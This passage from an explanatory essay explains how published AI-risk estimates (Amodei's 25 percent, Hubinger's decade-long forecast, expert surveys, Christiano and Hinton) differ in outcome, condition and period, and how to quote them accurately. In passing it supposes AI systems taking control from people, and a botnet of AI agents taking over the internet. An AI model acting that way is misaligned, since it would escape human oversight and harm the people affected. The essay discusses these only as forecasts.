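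His views on whether a slowdown was possible may also have changed, since a policy that seemed hopeless can look sensible if competitors might agree to stop racing. By the time Puel's introduction appeared, the same day as the essay, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both expressed support for a slowdown. Ma reports that Altman agreed about the need to slow down and hinted at a pact among the leading companies.

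This also makes it hard to say which way Amodei's forecast would have moved. His two reasons for slowing down should have raised it, but a better chance that companies and governments would cooperate should have lowered it. In the invented example, suppose the summer's events raised the risk without adequate effort from 50 to 60 percent. If the chance of adequate effort stayed at 53 percent, the overall risk would rise from 25 percent to about 30. If that chance rose to 65 percent because of the new willingness to slow down, the overall risk would fall to about 23 percent.

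So readers can't work out a new figure for Amodei from the essay or assume that he still holds the old one. He gave the old figure about a year before he published the essay, and he says that both of the things that changed his mind happened in 2026. Axios quoted the figure again three days before he publicly explained why his view of the situation had changed. He might still say 25 percent if asked today, but a writer who calls it his current estimate is guessing.

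## Quoting the figures and comparing them with other estimates

Two estimates of catastrophe are comparable if they describe the same outcome, assume the same conditions and cover the same period. Changing just one of these can change the number a lot. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts estimated several risks to humanity up to 2100. According to PauseAI's list, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent and the chance of an existential one at 3 percent. If one newspaper had reported only the first figure and another only the second, readers would have thought that experts disagreed by a factor of four, even though both figures came from the same group.

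### Amodei's 25 percent beside Hubinger's 10

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed that the danger was real. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade", in a post quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Axios pointed out that influential people in AI had been saying similar things for years, and listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for human extinction, Elon Musk's up to 20 percent, and Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

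The figures in that list don't show that Amodei is more than twice as pessimistic as the man who leads Anthropic's alignment research, though a reader who skims it will probably conclude that he is.

Hubinger's estimate covers only futures in which every human dies. Amodei's covers anything he would call "really, really badly", which is probably a much broader category. Since everyone dying is one way for things to go really badly, Hubinger's figure for the broader category must be at least as high as his figure for extinction. The tournament experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. Applying that ratio would put Hubinger's figure for catastrophe above 40 percent and Amodei's figure for extinction at about 6 percent. Nobody knows whether the ratio fits either man's views, but if it fits both, Hubinger is much more pessimistic than Amodei.

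The periods differ as well. Hubinger's forecast ends in September 2036, while Amodei's has no stated end. To compare them, we would need to know what share of Amodei's bad futures involve extinction (call it s) and in what share of those it happens within ten years (call it t). His figure for Hubinger's question would then be:

0.25 × s × t

This is above 10 percent only if s × t is above 0.4. Even if 80 percent of the extinctions came within the decade, more than half of Amodei's bad futures would have to end in extinction. That would only put his estimate above 10 percent, and Hubinger's "more than 10" could mean 11 or 40.

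Neither man stated a condition. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, so his forecast seems to take the company's efforts into account already. But Maxwell's article opens by saying that the 10 percent applies "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post. The addition makes Hubinger sound more reassuring than he was, because it implies that people know what the proper safeguards are and only have to install them.

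CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) states the outcome and the number correctly in its headline but leaves out the decade, which makes Hubinger's estimate look more like Amodei's than it is.

The two men also spoke a year apart, and a lot happened in AI in between. Hubinger might have given a lower number in September 2025, or Amodei a higher one in September 2026.

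### What 272 experts thought about the next five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey from MIT and the University of Queensland, states both a condition and a period for its estimates. The researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds, estimating how likely each was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030.

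They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the experts' average estimates for four of the 24:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
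| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The survey's 21.5 percent and Amodei's 25 percent refer to very different outcomes, although the figures are close. The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or equally serious damage to something like democracy. A botnet of AI agents that took over the internet, which Amodei thought might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, would qualify even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments using a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the survey's result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities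 or "mass harm that could kill millions", a description that omits financial losses.

The business-as-usual condition resembles both the current-efforts reading of Amodei's figure, since existing practices continue, and the no-further-effort reading, since nobody adds new measures. An expert who counted companies' regular safety upgrades as an existing practice would have imagined a safer world than one who counted each upgrade as a new measure. So even a carefully written condition leaves some room for interpretation, though far less than having no condition.

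Both columns are conditional forecasts. If an expert with these average views thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored all others, their unconditional forecast for dangerous capabilities would be about 17 percent. That is the number to compare with Amodei's if his figure is unconditional, but the survey didn't collect unconditional forecasts.

Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask the experts how likely it was that *any* of the 24 risks would end in catastrophe, which is presumably what Amodei's single figure covers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance under business as usual. Those risks plainly aren't independent, since an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent, but Saeri and colleagues warn readers against adding up the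 results in this way.

### Which researcher surveys set a date

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at top AI conferences and in top journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report on the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Its questions included how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

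The survey software assigned three versions of that question at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only about a quarter of the respondents got the version with a 100-year limit. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 14.4 percent. The medians for the other two versions were 5 and 10 percent. The time limit therefore made little difference, perhaps because most researchers thought the danger would come within a century, or because 5 percent is a convenient number for "unlikely but worth worrying about".

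The gap between the researchers' median of 5 and their mean of 14.4 can mislead anyone comparing surveys. A minority of very worried researchers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. The estimates from the 272 experts are means, so it would be unfair to compare them with the researchers' median and conclude that the experts were four times as worried.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that newspapers reported the 2023 result as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That is also wrong, because the question covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. According to the article's headline, the survey itself overstates the danger. This could happen if worried researchers were more likely to respond, and only 15 percent of those AI Impacts contacted did. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and AI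 Impacts found the same 5 percent median among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. A large bias in the median is therefore unlikely.

The most recent results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of charts about possible AI futures, the median was 10 percent, double that of the 2023 survey. Globaia doesn't convert this into an annual risk because the question has no date. The increase may be real, but one version of the 2023 question had already produced a median of 10 percent, so a comparison has to use the same version for both years. The publication date could also mislead readers, because the researchers surveyed gave their answers in December 2024, nine months before Amodei gave his 25 percent and long before the AI incidents of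 2026.

### Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and wrote an influential safety paper with Amodei in 2016, came close to giving a complete forecast in April 2023, when he published separate estimates for several outcomes. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. Either figure could be quoted as his "p(doom)". The ten years start when powerful AI is built, so the forecast has no fixed end date.

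In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. Axios quotes him saying the same week that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if people built it "without more robust alignment". This conditional estimate is high, since "expect" means more likely than not, but it does not cover how likely people are to build superintelligence that way. A headline such as "OpenAI adviser expects humanity to lose control" would wrongly present the estimate as unconditional.

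Two months later, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He named the outcome and the period, which Amodei has not done, but he gave no number. People call even a 5 percent chance high when the outcome is as bad as a plane crash, so we can't tell whether Christiano meant 10 percent or 60, or whether he was more worried than Amodei.

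The table compares these estimates. Where it gives no condition, the speaker may still have had one in mind.

| Who and when | Outcome | Stated condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | | None stated | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | | Ten years | More than 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | No additional measures | To late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
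| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | | 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | | To 2100 | 3% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | | Three years | "High risk" |

### Hinton's two numbers

An estimate can also depend on whose opinions it takes into account. In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, an organization that tests AI models, Hinton said his own impression was that the danger from AI was above 50 percent. He lowered that to between 10 and 20 percent when he took into account what other people thought.

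It can be sensible to hold both views. Suppose a woman adds up a restaurant bill and gets $90, but her four friends all get $70. She can't find a mistake, so her own arithmetic still gives $90, but she should bet on $70. Hinton's higher number is like her arithmetic, because it assumes that his own reasoning is sound, and his lower number is like her bet.

Odds of 1 to 1 are more than five times odds of 15 to 85, so the two numbers Hinton gave on a single day were further apart than the top and bottom of Amodei's 2023 range. Someone who didn't know about the adjustment would probably think he had changed his mind. PauseAI's list could easily give that impression, because it notes that Hinton recently said "kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10 percent.

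Hinton still gives the lower range. According to Scribner, he told CNN 10 to 20 percent in August 2026 and added that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In September he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. He was commenting on someone else's number, so this doesn't mean he has lowered his own.

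Amodei has never said whether his 25 percent is his own impression or an estimate adjusted toward other people's views. He has worked for years among people who worry about AI, and he also knows that many researchers think the danger is tiny. If he did adjust it, his own impression could be higher or lower than 25 percent, depending on whose views he gave most weight.

### What lists of p(doom) values are good for

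Most people who look up Amodei's p(doom) will find it in a list. PauseAI's list gives his name, his job and a percentage that links to the source. Some entries have notes, but his has none. PauseAI warns at the top of the page about differing definitions and missing time horizons, but it ranks the entries from highest to lowest, which encourages readers to compare them anyway.

Wikipedia also has a table, which lists Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent. That is his older range, but the table gives the date as September 17, 2025, when he said 25 percent. Some other entries are better, with notes that Hubinger's figure covers the next decade and that the 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, a longtime AI safety researcher, applies if somebody creates superintelligence.

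Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think anyone can control advanced AI, and marks those who build or fund it. It includes a warning to compare the numbers with caution. Globaia's chart uses a different symbol for each of four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. Amodei's 25 percent plainly answers the last question. Globaia also leaves out any figure it can't trace to the person's own words. Its chart has the best design of the four compilations, though the symbols don't show the conditions or period attached to each estimate.

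The best argument for such lists is that they correct the belief that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. AI Impacts says people have often assumed this, and that even rough guesses from researchers show it is false. It adds that governments have to guess how large AI's dangers and benefits are when they decide whether to regulate it or speed it up, even if nobody writes down a number. A list also helps readers find the original statements.

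Some critics think the numbers do more harm than good. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says that most people who hear "10 percent" from an alignment researcher will take it for an expert measurement. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, but nobody has ever observed AI causing an extinction. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the probability. He also complains that Hubinger only graduated from college in 2019, which seems irrelevant because older researchers have no AI-caused extinctions to study either.

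Gold is right that these numbers are judgments and that many readers will mistake them for measurements. But dropping them, as he suggests, would lose useful information. Christiano warns of "high risk" without giving a number, so a legislator can't tell whether he thinks disaster is likely or merely too likely to ignore. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. It would be better to keep the number and say clearly that it's a personal judgment.

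Lists of estimates have two other problems that a warning at the top can't fix. People who think the whole question is silly seldom give a number, so they are easy to leave out, which makes the field look more worried than it is. And if speakers adjust their estimates toward one another's, as Hinton does, the published numbers will bunch together and look like independent agreement. Averaging them would count some opinions several times.

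### How to quote Amodei

A short and accurate version of the 2025 figure would be:

In a September 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" with AI. In published accounts of the interview, he did not give a time period or say whether the figure allowed for future safety efforts.

For the earlier range:

> On a podcast released in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

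A writer who wants to mention Hubinger as well could put it like this:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10 percent. A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That phrase covers more than human extinction, and he stated no deadline.

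These sentences are longer than "Amodei's p(doom) is 25 percent", but most of the extra words prevent specific misreadings. If there is room for only one detail, the best one to keep is his own phrase, "really, really badly", because it is at least vague enough to discourage readers from expecting a precise forecast.

| Faulty wording | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Amodei sees a 25 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity." | He didn't say extinction. | "Amodei sees a 25 percent chance that things go 'really, really badly' with AI." |
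| "Amodei puts the risk at 25 percent unless companies add safeguards." | He stated no such condition. | End the sentence after "25 percent". |
| "Amodei gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030." | He gave no deadline. | Delete "by 2030". |
| "Amodei has raised his estimate from 10 to 25 percent." | The old range already reached 25. | "Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and a figure of 25 percent in 2025." |
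| "Amodei now believes the risk is 25 percent." | He hasn't clearly repeated the figure since September 2025. | "In September 2025, Amodei put the risk at 25 percent." |
| "Amodei is more worried than Hubinger." | They answered different questions. | Give each man's outcome and period. |

### What an interviewer should ask

An interviewer who asks Amodei for his p(doom) again will probably get another number that nobody can interpret. It would be better to put the outcome, the condition and the period into the question, and then change one of them at a time:

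1. "Allowing for everything you expect companies and governments to do, what is the chance that by the end of 2035 AI has killed at least a tenth of humanity, or permanently taken control away from people?"
2. "What would that number be if safety work and regulation stayed at today's level?"
3. "What is the chance, by the same date, that AI kills everyone?"
4. "How much of the risk would still lie ahead if we got to the end of 2035 safely?"
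5. "Is that your own impression, or have you adjusted it for what other people think?"
6. "What would you have said in September 2025, and what has changed since?"

The second answer would show whether his main figure already assumes more effort than people are making now. The interviewer could compare the third answer directly with Hubinger's estimate, allowing for the slightly different end dates. If Amodei objected to the definition in the first question, he could give his own, which would be just as useful.

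Amodei may reasonably say that he can't be so precise. The interviewer could then ask what range he would give and which end of it he finds more plausible.

It would also help to ask Amodei what he expects to see by the end of 2027 that someone who puts the risk at 1 percent doesn't. His answer would help people judge his forecasts before 2035. A forecast of extinction is hard to score, since nobody would be left to check it if it came true. But if he gave a probability that, for example, AI agents would cause at least $10 billion of damage in a single incident by the end of 2027, people could check that forecast while there was still time to act on the result.
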